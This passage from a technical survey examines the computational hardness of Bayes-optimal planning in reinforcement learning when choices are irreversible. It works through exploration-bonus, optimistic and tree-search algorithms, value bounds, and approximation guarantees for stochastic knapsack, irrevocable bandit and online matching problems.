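The theorem is more useful when the agent is unsure of both the state and the hypothesis. Suppose there are three hypotheses, and the sensor shows the true state only half the time. A grid would have to cover beliefs over all combinations of state and hypothesis, so its size would be exponential in the number of states. Observability is still zero, but an agent that copies the sensor's reading and guesses the hypothesis gets both right at least one time in six. Planning therefore takes quasi-polynomial time, even if the transitions include many traps.

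### When the agent runs out of things to learn

Arumugam and Singh measure difficulty by how long the agent can remain uncertain. For a given policy, they find the first step by which the agent is guaranteed to know the true hypothesis, whatever has happened. The information horizon $\mathcal I$ is the latest such step over all policies.

After step $\mathcal I$, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. A planner can solve all $N$ of these MDPs in advance and use the table of beliefs only for the first $\mathcal I$ steps. If $X$ is the number of combinations of state and grid belief, the cost falls from order $NSAXH$ to order

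$$NSA\big(X\,\mathcal I+S(H-\mathcal I)\big).$$

With 100 states, 1,000 grid beliefs, a horizon of 10,000 steps and $\mathcal I=20$, this takes about 330 times less work, but the factor $X$ remains and grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses.

The definition assumes a finite list of hypotheses that contains the true one, and it requires the agent to become completely certain under every policy, including foolish ones. If the agent can fail to learn the truth under even one policy, $\mathcal I$ is infinite. This often happens when there is a trap, because an agent that jumps straight into a pit where all hypotheses look alike will never find out which one is true. Random evidence also makes $\mathcal I$ infinite, because no number of cards makes the player in the card game completely certain.

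Arumugam and Singh address this by rounding beliefs to a finite set that includes certainty about each hypothesis, so that an agent that is nearly certain counts as certain. If rounding moves at most $\delta$ of the probability and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, they bound the loss in total reward by $4\delta(H-1)H^2$. For $H=100$ steps, guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.01 per step through this bound requires a set of beliefs about 200 times finer than the grid above. The planner also has to be given $\mathcal I$ in advance, and Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that a designer will seldom know it or be able to compute it.

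A short information horizon doesn't make planning easy if the permanent choice comes first. Suppose both sinks in the clause construction displayed the hidden clause. Every policy would then reveal the true hypothesis within $n$ actions, however long the agent went on collecting rewards. But by then the agent would already be in one of the sinks, and choosing the assignment that led there would be as hard as before.

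## Do near-Bayes-optimal algorithms keep their guarantees when there are traps?

Several algorithms make each decision in polynomial time and are proven to be "near-Bayes-optimal". For general priors with traps, no fast planner can come close to the Bayes-optimal value in every problem unless P = NP, so "near-Bayes-optimal" must mean something weaker here. It means that the agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The theorems do not specify when those other steps occur, and the agent can enter a trap in a single step.

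### A bonus for unfamiliar actions

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a Dirichlet prior, which works like a table of past observations. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the table has a count $\alpha(s,a,s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. The agent estimates the probability of a transition by dividing its count by the total, $\alpha_0(s,a)$, and adds one to the count each time it observes that transition. The prior is "flat", meaning that observing the result of one action in one state doesn't change the agent's estimates for any other state-action pair.

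At every step, their algorithm solves an ordinary MDP with the estimated probabilities and the reward

$$R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}.$$

The calculation is fast because it ignores future changes in the belief. The bonus substitutes for the value of what the agent would learn. Kolter and Ng prove that with $\beta=2H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, the inflated value is never below the Bayes-optimal value. The bonus shrinks as the counts grow, so the overestimate shrinks too.

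Their guarantee concerns the total reward over the next $H$ steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. Let $A_t$ be the agent's policy at step $t$, when its belief is $b_t$ and its state is $s_t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_H^{A_t}(b_t,s_t)\ \ge\ V_H^*(b_t,s_t)-\varepsilon$$

on all but about $SAH^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to a constant and a logarithm. Both sides start from $s_t$, the state the agent has already reached.

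### Two doors

A variant of the earlier one-way door example tests this guarantee. The agent now starts outside both rooms, chooses between two doors and can never come back. The left door leads to the safe room, which gives a reward of 0.9 per step. The right door leads either to a good room, which gives 1 per step, or to an empty one. The prior counts for the right door are 0.01 for the good room and 0.99 for the empty one, and the agent knows everything else. If it looks 100 steps ahead and spends the first step choosing, the left door is worth 89.1 and the right door 0.99.

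The bonus for the right door is $2\cdot100^2/(1+1)=10{,}000$, so the agent goes right. Kolter and Ng's proof also works with a bonus of at most $H$, but a bonus of 100 would still send the agent right. After that it has no choices left, so its policy is exactly Bayes-optimal for the state it is in. The agent has taken one suboptimal step, while the bound allows about 80 billion such steps with four states, two actions and $\varepsilon=10$.

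To see what the count misses, write $x_t$ for the state and belief at step $t$, and $Q^*(x,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ and then acting Bayes-optimally. With discounted, rescaled values, the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual actions:

$$V^{\text{Bayes}}-V^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(V^*(x_t)-Q^*(x_t,a_t)\big).$$

In the two-door problem with $\gamma=0.99$, the first term is about 0.88 and the others are zero. Limiting the number of large terms limits the sum only if each term is small compared with the total value at stake. This is true over a long horizon without traps, but with a trap, a single term can be nearly as large as that total.

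The guarantee can also miss losses that occur beyond the horizon $H$. Suppose the right door always leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for 200 steps and nothing afterwards. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead goes right. The theorem compares it with the best policy for those 100 steps, which also goes right, so the later loss isn't counted. A large enough $H$ would include the loss, but the number of steps without a guarantee grows much faster than $H$. It grows like $H^4$ if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the maximum total reward.

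### Optimism about transitions

Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, apply the optimism to the transition probabilities, since these are what the agent is unsure about. In their algorithm, BOLT, the planner chooses an action $a$ together with a next state $\sigma$ that it would like to reach. It then estimates the probabilities as if it had seen $a$ lead to $\sigma$ another $\eta$ times:

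$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a,\sigma)=\frac{\alpha(s,a,s')+\eta\,\mathbf 1[s'=\sigma]}{\alpha_0(s,a)+\eta}.$$

Araya-López and colleagues prove that, for flat Dirichlet priors and $\eta=H$, BOLT is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about $SAH^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Values are discounted sums without rescaling, and $H$ is how far ahead the planner must calculate to reach the desired accuracy. The same analysis gives $H^4$ instead of $H^2$ for the exploration bonus. They also report errors in Kolter and Ng's original proof, which they say can be fixed.

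At the right door, $\eta=100$ raises the estimated chance of reaching the good room from 1% to 99%, so BOLT goes through it. Even $\eta=10$ raises the estimate to 91%, which is enough for BOLT to choose the right door over the left.

BOLT does go left if the prior is firmer. With counts of 1 and 99 instead of 0.01 and 0.99, its estimate with $\eta=100$ is only 50.5%. The other agent goes right because its exploration bonus is still 198. The agents differ because BOLT's optimism can only raise a probability, which cannot exceed 1, whereas a bonus can exceed any reward the agent could actually earn.

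BOLT's theorem again starts from the current state and belief, so it covers an agent already in the empty room. In the two-door problem, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to a tenth of the maximum value, its bound allows about 70 million steps without a guarantee, but the first 459 steps account for 99% of the discounted reward.

The hardness proofs don't rule out a better theorem for flat Dirichlet priors. These priors model the transitions for each action in each state independently, whereas in the clause construction one hidden clause affects transitions in many states.

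### Tree search with a limited budget

BFS3, a tree search that Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, propose for much more general priors, looks through possible futures and updates the belief along the way. It works as follows:

1. For each action, draw a hypothesis from the current belief and then a next state from that hypothesis. Do this $C$ times.
2. Give each new node of the tree an upper and a lower bound on its value, starting with the highest and lowest values possible.
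3. Go down the tree to depth $d$, each time taking the action with the highest upper bound and favouring the outcome whose bounds are furthest apart.
4. On the way back up, revise the bounds with the Bellman equation, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the two-door problem, BFS3 samples what lies beyond both doors. Nearly every sample of the right door leads to an empty room, so BFS3 chooses the left.

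The theorem has two conditions. The search budget must be large enough to estimate values accurately when the search is run on the true MDP, and the agent must have an accurate estimate of what an action does in a state after observing it there some number $K$ of times. Then, with high probability, BFS3 is approximately Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. The proof uses the fact that an unfinished search overestimates values. If an estimate is too high, there is something to learn in that part of the tree, so the agent goes there and learns it. The agent ignores observations of an action in a state after the first $K$, so it can learn something new at most $KSA$ times.

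The clause construction meets both conditions. If the hidden clause were known, a search would have at most $n+2$ states to examine at each depth, and a single observation shows what an action does. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, $K=1$, $S=52$ and $A=2$, so the proof allows for 104 discoveries. But the agent makes at most 50 choices before it lands in a sink. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the loss from any of these choices, and it doesn't contradict the problem's NP-hardness.

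### Searching the whole tree

With enough passes, BFS3 chooses the same action as sparse sampling, an older method by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng that expands the entire tree of samples. This stronger guarantee still holds when there are traps, because the search values each action by everything that can follow from it, including getting stuck, and the guarantee applies to every decision, including the first.

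The drawback is that the tree can have up to $(AC)^d$ nodes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth. Asmuth and Littman also call the worst-case value of $C$ a "ludicrous number".

*Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (Dimitrakakis, 2009) analyses a simpler search that lists every outcome instead of sampling. The analysis does not exclude traps. If each node has $\phi$ combinations of action and outcome, looking $k$ steps ahead takes at most $\phi^{k+1}$ evaluations. With this lookahead and rewards between 0 and 1, the rescaled loss from one decision is at most $\gamma^k$.

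The losses from successive decisions add up, so keeping the total below 0.1 requires a loss of at most $0.1(1-\gamma)$ per decision. For two actions with two outcomes each and $\gamma=0.9$, the search must look 44 steps ahead, which takes about $10^{27}$ evaluations. For $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about $10^{415}$ evaluations. By contrast, the size of the table of beliefs in the previous section is polynomial in the horizon but exponential in the number of hypotheses.

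Dimitrakakis also studies searches that drop an action once its upper bound falls below the value of another. To discard an action that is worse by $\Delta$, these searches must still go about $\log\Delta/\log\gamma$ steps deep (with values rescaled), so near-ties continue to take a lot of computation.

### Monte Carlo planning

Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoids updating beliefs inside the tree. Each simulation draws one hypothesis from the current belief and uses it all the way down. At a node $x$ that earlier simulations have visited, it takes the action with the highest

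$$Q(x,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(x)}{N(x,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average reward so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. When it reaches a new node, it plays on with a simple default policy and adds the result to the averages along its path. Simulations whose hypothesis disagrees with a history never reach that history's node, so the hypotheses that do arrive there have the right posterior distribution automatically.

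As the number of simulations grows, the value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error from ignoring very distant rewards. This holds with or without traps, for the first decision as well as later ones. However, the theorem doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. According to the same paper, the selection rule has no finite-time regret bound and can take a long time to find a good policy hidden among poor ones.

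The clause game with ten rounds and a safe exit worth 0.3 may cause such a failure. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns nearly 1. A default policy that sets the variables at random gets through all ten rounds only $(7/8)^{10}$, or 26%, of the time, so the exit looks better until the search finds a much better assignment. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial number of simulations is enough for every formula.

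### Upper bounds for a particular problem

Even without a general guarantee, it may be possible to show that a policy does well on a particular problem. Simulating the policy gives a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value. If an upper bound on that value is close to the lower bound, the policy is nearly Bayes-optimal and further search can improve it only slightly.

The hindsight value is the simplest upper bound. One can estimate it by drawing hypotheses from the prior, solving each as an ordinary MDP and averaging their optimal values. When every hypothesis is communicating, the regret bound for UCRL2 implies that this upper bound becomes tight in the long-horizon limit.

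With traps, the gap between the hindsight value and the Bayes-optimal value can remain. Suppose there are $N$ doors, exactly one of which leads to a good sink, and the agent can open only one. The hindsight value tends to 1 and the Bayes-optimal value to $1/N$. The same gap occurs in the independent-set problem when every two vertices are neighbours. The guarantee of the simple $1/N$ planner implies that the hindsight value is never more than $N$ times the Bayes-optimal value.

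Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, show how to tighten this bound. They let the agent see the hidden facts $\omega$ in advance, but charge it a penalty $z(a,\omega)$ for its actions $a$. The penalty must average zero or less for every policy that doesn't look ahead. For any such policy $\pi$ with total reward $r$,

$$\mathbb E[r(\pi)]\ \le\ \mathbb E[r(\pi)-z(\pi)]\ \le\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_a\big(r(a,\omega)-z(a,\omega)\big)\Big].$$

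The first step holds because the penalty doesn't lower the average reward of $\pi$, and the second because seeing the future can only help. Setting the penalty to zero gives the hindsight value.

In the $N$-door problem, the penalty subtracts $1-1/N$ from the agent's reward when it opens the right door and adds $1/N$ when it opens a wrong one. An agent that guesses is right with probability $1/N$, so its average penalty is zero. An agent that sees the answer now gets $1/N$ whichever door it opens, so the upper bound falls from 1 to $1/N$.

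Brown and colleagues prove that a penalty with no gap always exists. But Brown and Smith (2022) point out in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that this ideal penalty depends on the optimal value function, and someone who already knew that function would not need a bound. In practice, they use approximate value functions instead.

Complexity theory also limits what penalties can do. Suppose every problem had a near-ideal penalty with a short description, and a computer could calculate the resulting bound quickly. In the clause construction, a bound below 1 in the long-horizon limit proves that no assignment satisfies the formula. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of this, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

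Penalties can still work well for some families of problems. Brown and colleagues use them to obtain tight bounds, with little extra computation, for the problem of ordering stock when demand follows an unknown and changing distribution. *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* (Balseiro and Brown, 2019) uses penalties to prove that simple policies become optimal in certain problems as the problems grow large.

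### Lower bounds from simple policies

Any policy gives a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value, but the bound can be poor even for a common method, which averages the transition probabilities over the prior and follows the best policy for the resulting MDP.

Suppose a door either opens at the first attempt or never opens, with equal probability. The room behind it gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent can instead settle permanently in a room that gives 0.6 per step. With 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy tries the door once and settles if it doesn't open, for an expected total of 79.2. The hindsight value is 79.5, so the upper bound is nearly exact here. In the averaged MDP, however, the door opens half the time on *each* attempt. The best policy there keeps trying until only a few steps remain, and its expected total in the real problem is just over 50.

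Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, computes a better memoryless policy, which can depend on the state and the step number. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps a separate value for each hypothesis. In each state, it picks the action with the highest average value over the prior. The time per step is proportional to $NS^2A$. In a test with eight MDPs, the policy's bound was much higher than the bound from the averaged MDP when the agent was very uncertain, and the two coincided when the agent was nearly certain.

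The method doesn't always find the best memoryless policy. In the jammed-door example, that policy tries the door at step 1 and settles at step 2, which is Bayes-optimal. But the algorithm ignores the evidence from a failed attempt and gives both hypotheses their prior weight at every step, so its policy tries the door many times. In the clause construction, the best memoryless policy is also Bayes-optimal, so finding it is NP-hard.

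Dimitrakakis proves that if no history moves the agent's belief by more than $\varepsilon$, measured as the sum of absolute differences, the rescaled loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a horizon of 100 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way requires that the belief move by no more than 0.001. The theorem holds even when there are traps, but an agent whose belief moves so little learns almost nothing before it has to choose.

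### Does the worst case matter in practice?

Hardness proofs concern the worst problems of each size, and the problems people want to solve may be much easier. Asmuth and Littman assume that a small search budget is enough, a premise they call "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". Benchmarks give this some support, although most contain no traps.

The table gives average total rewards. "Bonus" is Kolter and Ng's method. The chain results come from Araya-López and colleagues, the next three rows from the BAMCP paper, and the last from Asmuth and Littman.

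| Benchmark | Average total reward | Trap? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 5 states | Bonus with $\beta=1$: 343; BOLT with $\eta=7$: 290; BOLT with $\eta=150$: 279; no optimism: 230; bonus with $\beta=150$: 165 | No |
| Double loop, 9 states | BAMCP: 388; bonus: 386; BFS3: 382 | No |
| 10 × 10 grid | BAMCP: 33; BFS3: 10; bonus: 10 | No |
| Maze, 264 states | BAMCP: 965; BFS3: 241; bonus: 185 | No |
| Wumpus World, 4 × 4 grid | BFS3 with 500 passes: 0.267; with 1,000: 0.358; with 5,000: 0.499 | Yes |

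In the chain problem, the bonus method works best with small bonuses that the theorem doesn't cover. The agent earns most by working its way to the far end, and a wrong move only sends it back to the start. With $\beta=150$, the method does worse than an agent with no optimism, yet the theorem would require about $\beta=45{,}000$ for the experiment's horizon of roughly 150 steps. An agent with a small bonus would also take the left door in the two-door problem.

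BAMCP did best on all the benchmarks in its paper, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) cites later experiments in which BAMCP came close to the best results of the time in a range of environments. The BAMCP paper also compares its choices with Bayes-optimal ones in problems with a single state, for which a fast exact method exists. BAMCP converged slowly mainly where the options had nearly equal values, such as 10.088 and 10.084. No action in these problems is a trap, so a wrong choice loses little reward.

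Wumpus World is the only benchmark in the table where a mistake is permanent. It is the grid with hidden pits on which Brunskill also tested planning, and the agent has only one arrow to kill the monster. BFS3's average reward nearly doubled when it searched ten times as much. A bonus proposed by Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, based on the variance of the agent's belief, earned 0.508 after tuning. Asmuth and Littman don't give the Bayes-optimal value, so these scores don't show how far either method falls short of it.

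In Wumpus World, the agent also feels a breeze in every square next to a pit, so it often has a chance to turn back. The grid with a hidden hole that van der Vegt and colleagues' planner solved in six seconds has such warnings too. In the clause construction, the agent can't turn back, and it doesn't learn that its assignment has failed until it lands in the bad sink.

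## Which problems with irrevocable choices still allow good guarantees?

A fast planner can guarantee a constant fraction of the Bayes-optimal value in some problems where the agent can't undo any of its choices. The best-studied examples involve packing, matching and selling. Their priors often contain far too many hypotheses to list. If each of 100 items has two possible sizes, there are about $10^{30}$ hypotheses. But when the sizes are independent, a short table describes the whole prior, and planners can run in time polynomial in the table's length, which is much faster than weak feasibility requires.

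### Packing items of unknown size

*Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) studies an agent that fills a knapsack of capacity 1. Each item $i$ has a known value $v_i$ and a random size $s_i$ with a known distribution, independent of the other sizes. The agent learns an item's size only by inserting it, and can't take it out again. The first item that doesn't fit earns nothing and ends the process.

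Suppose a knapsack has capacity 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. The first has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, the second has size 0.8, and the third has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order earns 1.5 on average. An adaptive agent can insert the first item, see its size, and then insert the second if it will fit and the third otherwise, which earns 1.75 on average. In larger problems, the decision tree for the best adaptive policy can be exponentially large, and some questions about such policies are PSPACE-hard.

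Even so, a fast planner can find a fixed order that earns at least 1/4 of what the best adaptive policy earns. The proof first shows that the items any adaptive policy tries to insert have an expected total mass of at most 2, where an item of size $s_i$ has mass $\mu_i=\mathbb E[\min(s_i,1)]$. The capped sizes $\min(s_i,1)$ of these items add up to at most 2, because the items that fit have a total size of at most 1 and the one that overflows adds at most 1 more. Each item's size is independent of the decision to insert it, so the expected total mass equals the expected total capped size.

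Let $x_i$ be the probability that the policy tries item $i$, and let $w_i=v_i\Pr(s_i\le1)$. The policy then earns at most $\Phi(2)$, where

$$\Phi(c)=\max\Big\{\sum_i w_ix_i\ :\ \sum_i\mu_ix_i\le c,\ 0\le x_i\le1\Big\}.$$

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Here the solution simply takes items in order of $w_i/\mu_i$.

If every item has a small mass, the planner can insert the items in that same order. Items with a total mass of $M$ all fit with probability at least $1-M$. This bound falls from 1 to 0 as $M$ grows from 0 to 1, but the items with the most value per unit of mass come first, so the planner earns at least $\Phi(1)/2$ in expectation. Doubling the capacity at most doubles $\Phi$, so this is at least $\Phi(2)/4$. For larger items, Dean and colleagues also consider inserting a single valuable item, and use a tighter linear program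 to prove the same ratio.

The hindsight value would be useless as an upper bound here. For example, there might be $n$ items worth 1 each, each equally likely to have size 0 or slightly more than 1. On average, an agent that knew the sizes could pack $n/2$ items, but no policy without this knowledge earns more than 1.

*Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) surveys and improves the known ratios. Fast adaptive planners can guarantee as close as we like to half of the best adaptive value. For fixed orders, the best known general guarantee is still 1/4 of that value, and in some problems no fixed order achieves more than about 0.73 of it.

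Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study a riskier version of the knapsack problem, in which an overflow forfeits everything already packed. The agent can stop at any time, so it can control this risk. A fast planner can guarantee about 0.155 of the best adaptive value, using a number of adaptive decisions that doesn't grow with the number of items. *A PTAS for a Class of Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2018) shows that a planner given a slightly larger knapsack, with $1+\varepsilon$ times the capacity, can earn at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the best value for the original capacity.

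### Options the agent cannot take up again

A shop trying out new products must decide which ones to keep on its shelves. In *Irrevocable Multi-Armed Bandit Policies*, Farias and Madan (2008) model this as a bandit problem with $n$ products, room for $k$ of them at a time, and $T$ weeks. Each week a product is on the shelf, it earns some reward and the shop learns more about how popular it is. The shop can never bring back a product it has dropped, and Farias and Madan compare its earnings with those of the best policy that may bring products back.

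Their planner first replaces the limit of $k$ products each week with a limit of $kT$ product-weeks in total, on average. A linear program then finds a separate policy for each product $i$, with expected reward $\mathbb E[R_i]$ and expected time on the shelf $\mathbb E[T_i]$. The shop ranks the products by $\mathbb E[R_i]/\mathbb E[T_i]$, starts with the top $k$, and follows each product's policy. When a policy stops stocking its product, the shop drops that product for good and moves on to the next in the ranking.

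This earns at least 1/8 of the best unrestricted value if products have decreasing returns, meaning that each extra week on the shelf adds no more expected reward than the week before. The proof loses a factor of two in each of three steps:

1. The top-ranked products that use up half of the $kT$ product-weeks provide at least half of the relaxed value.
2. If the shop tried them one at a time, some might not get a turn before half of the product-weeks had gone. The products with the most reward per week come first, so at least half of the remaining value survives on average.
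3. With $k$ products on the shelves at once, each of those that get a turn starts before week $T/2$. It therefore has time for at least $T/2$ weeks, which provide at least half of its reward because returns are decreasing.

Step 2 uses independence, because the time that earlier products take must be unrelated to how good the next one is. In simulations with 100 or 500 products, the planner averaged between 87% and 94% of an upper bound on the unrestricted optimum.

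The planner can fail badly when returns are not decreasing. Suppose a shop has room for one product at a time and 100 weeks to sell. Product A pays 2 in its first week and nothing afterwards, while product B pays 100, but only in its hundredth week. A has the better return per week (2 against 1), so the shop starts with it. That leaves only 99 weeks for B, so the shop earns 2 instead of 100.

### Matching passengers to taxis

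Online matching is a closer parallel to planning with traps, because its choices are permanent by definition and a strong hardness result applies. *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which a company has several taxis, and each can serve one passenger. Passengers come in a known order. Passenger $t$ appears with probability $p_t$, independently of the others, and is worth $w_{i,t}$ if taxi $i$ takes them. When a passenger appears, the company must immediately assign a free taxi or turn the passenger away.

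Most earlier work on such problems compared policies with the hindsight value. Suppose one taxi can serve either a first passenger, who is certain to appear and worth 1, or a second, who appears with probability 0.01 and is worth 100. The best policy earns 1, while the hindsight value is 1.99. No amount of computation can close this gap, so Papadimitriou and colleagues compare planners with the Bayes-optimal value instead.

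Estimating the Bayes-optimal value to within some constant ratio below 1 is PSPACE-hard. The proof uses a new form of the clause game with coins, in which each variable has a "true" taxi and a "false" taxi. For a variable that the agent sets, a passenger worth 1 always appears and can take either taxi, and the taxi left over determines the variable's value. For a variable set by chance, the passenger appears half the time and can take only the "true" taxi.

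The last passengers represent the $m$ clauses, one for each clause. Each can take any taxi that would satisfy their clause. They appear with probability only $m^{-4}$ but are each worth $m^4/(2k)$, where $k$ is the largest number of clauses in which any variable appears. Two of them are very unlikely to appear. If only one appears, a suitable taxi is free exactly when the agent's assignment satisfies that passenger's clause.

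The constant in this result is very close to 1. It leaves room for a planner that guarantees well over half of the Bayes-optimal value, and the way to find one is again a linear program. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the probability that a policy gives taxi $i$ to passenger $t$. Every policy satisfies

$$\sum_i x_{i,t}\le p_t,\qquad 0\le x_{i,t}\le p_t\Big(1-\sum_{t'<t}x_{i,t'}\Big),$$

so the largest value of $\sum_{i,t}w_{i,t}x_{i,t}$ under these constraints is an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value. The first constraint holds because a passenger who doesn't appear can't take a taxi. The second holds because passenger $t$ must appear *and* taxi $i$ must still be free. These events are independent, since the company can't know in advance whether the passenger will come.

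An agent with hindsight can violate the second constraint by saving the taxi exactly when a valuable passenger is on the way. In the one-taxi example, it gives the taxi to the first passenger with probability 0.99 and to the second with probability 0.01. A company without hindsight must satisfy $x_2\le0.01(1-x_1)$, so $x_1+100x_2\le1$. The constraint therefore lowers the upper bound from 1.99 to the true value of 1.

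With one taxi, the linear program always gives the exact answer, but with more it can overestimate the best policy's value. Suppose passenger 1 can take only taxi A and passenger 2 only taxi B, and each appears independently half the time. Passenger 3 always appears and can take either taxi. Each passenger is worth 1. The linear program gives passenger 3 each taxi with probability 1/2, for a total value of 2. But passengers 1 and 2 both appear a quarter of the time, leaving no taxi for passenger 3, so the best policy earns 1.75.

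To turn the solution into a policy, each free taxi offers itself to passenger $t$ with probability

$$\frac{x_{i,t}}{p_t\big(1-\sum_{t'<t}x_{i,t'}\big)},$$

which the second constraint keeps at or below 1. The passenger takes the most valuable offer. Taxis whose offers lose also retire with probability $p_t$, so that each taxi stays available exactly as often as the linear program assumes.

Let $q$ be the total probability, given that passenger $t$ appears, of the matches worth at least $w$ in the linear program. If the taxis make their offers independently, the passenger gets an offer worth at least $w$ with probability at least

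$$1-e^{-q}\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)q.$$

This is true for every $w$, so the policy earns at least $1-1/e$, or about 0.632, of the linear program's value. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to simplify an earlier proof of the ratio. Papadimitriou and colleagues' method had guaranteed 0.51.

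Braverman and colleagues improve the ratio to 0.678 by coordinating the offers. If ten free taxis each make an offer independently with probability 1/10, the passenger gets no offer 35% of the time. Pivotal sampling, an older rounding method, keeps each taxi's probability at 1/10 but ensures that exactly one makes an offer. Some loss remains because the set of free taxis is random. *The Keychain Problem* (2025) still gives 0.678 as the best known ratio.

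The problem remains hard with simpler fares or a different order of arrival. Teng and Yang (2026), in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching*, prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant below 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee as its approximation ratio. This holds even when all passengers come from the same distribution, every fare is equal and each passenger can use exactly two taxis.

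The method is harder to extend to buyers who each want several items. *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (Sun, Tang and Wang, 2025) guarantees slightly more than half of the Bayes-optimal value if buyers have submodular valuations, meaning that an extra item is worth less to a buyer who already has more. For a broader class of valuations, the corresponding linear program can overstate the best value by a factor of two, so it can't be used to prove a ratio above 1/2.

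### One draw that decides everything

So far, the passengers have been independent. *The Keychain Problem* considers matching where a single hidden hypothesis, drawn once, sets all the edge weights, and obtains a ratio of $1-1/e$. The running time depends on the number of hypotheses $N$, which is the number of possible draws.

The linear program gives a direct proof. Let each hypothesis be a complete table of fares. What the company sees doesn't depend on how it assigns its taxis, so $N$ hypotheses and $n$ passengers produce at most $Nn$ different histories. The linear program can then have a separate variable $x_{i,h}$ for each taxi $i$ and history $h$, with the constraints

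$$\sum_i x_{i,h}\le1,\qquad 0\le x_{i,h}\le 1-\sum_{h'\text{ before }h}x_{i,h'}.$$

The taxis make independent offers as before, and the same calculation applies to every history. Like the hard instances, this problem has permanent choices and an explicit list of hypotheses, but its ratio stays at 0.632 however large $N$ is.

An even better guarantee is possible when the agent makes only one choice. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees $n$ offers one at a time and may accept one of them. The distribution of the offers depends on a hidden draw from $K$ possible worlds, so each offer is also evidence about later ones. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the paper's planner earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value. When the offers in each world are independent and identically distributed, the planner runs in polynomial time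 for any fixed $\varepsilon$. In general, the exponent of the running time also contains $\log^* n$, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to bring $n$ down to 1, which is at most 5 for any realistic $n$.

The planner improves a simple rule step by step. Let $Z_t$ be the expected value of the highest of all $n$ offers, given those seen so far, and suppose the simple rule earns at least a share $\alpha$ of the initial expectation. The planner flips a weighted coin. It either follows the simple rule or draws a random cutoff $Q$ between $\alpha$ and 1 and accepts the first offer of at least $Q Z_t$. The cutoff does well when some offer comes close to $Z_t$, and the simple rule covers the remaining cases. With the right weights, the combination earns at least

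$$\frac{1}{1+\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

of the Bayes-optimal value. Starting from $\alpha=1/e$, this is 1/2. The same step also produces a tighter upper bound to replace $Z_t$, so the planner can repeat it, raising the share to 0.59, then 0.66, then 0.70, and eventually as close to 1 as required.

### Choices with diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a general condition under which a greedy planner does well. An agent picks up to $k$ items from a set. Each has a hidden state, which the agent sees after picking it, and a known prior covers all the states jointly. Write $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ for the expected gain from picking item $e$ after the observations $\psi$. The problem is adaptive submodular if more observations never increase this gain:

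$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')\qquad\text{whenever }\psi'\text{ contains }\psi.$$

The objective is also adaptive monotone if the expected gain is never negative. When both conditions hold, always picking the item with the largest expected gain earns at least $1-1/e$ of what the best adaptive policy earns.

To see why, let $G_\ell$ be the greedy planner's expected value after $\ell$ picks and $V^*$ the best value with $k$ picks. Suppose the agent followed the best policy after its $\ell$ greedy picks. By monotonicity, it would end up with at least $V^*$ on average. By submodularity, none of the $k$ additional picks would gain more on average than the next greedy pick. So

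$$V^*-G_\ell\ \le\ k\,(G_{\ell+1}-G_\ell).$$

Each greedy pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, so after $k$ picks the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^kV^*\le V^*/e$, and the greedy policy achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the optimal value $V^*$. Uriel Feige's work on covering problems shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP, even when nothing is hidden.

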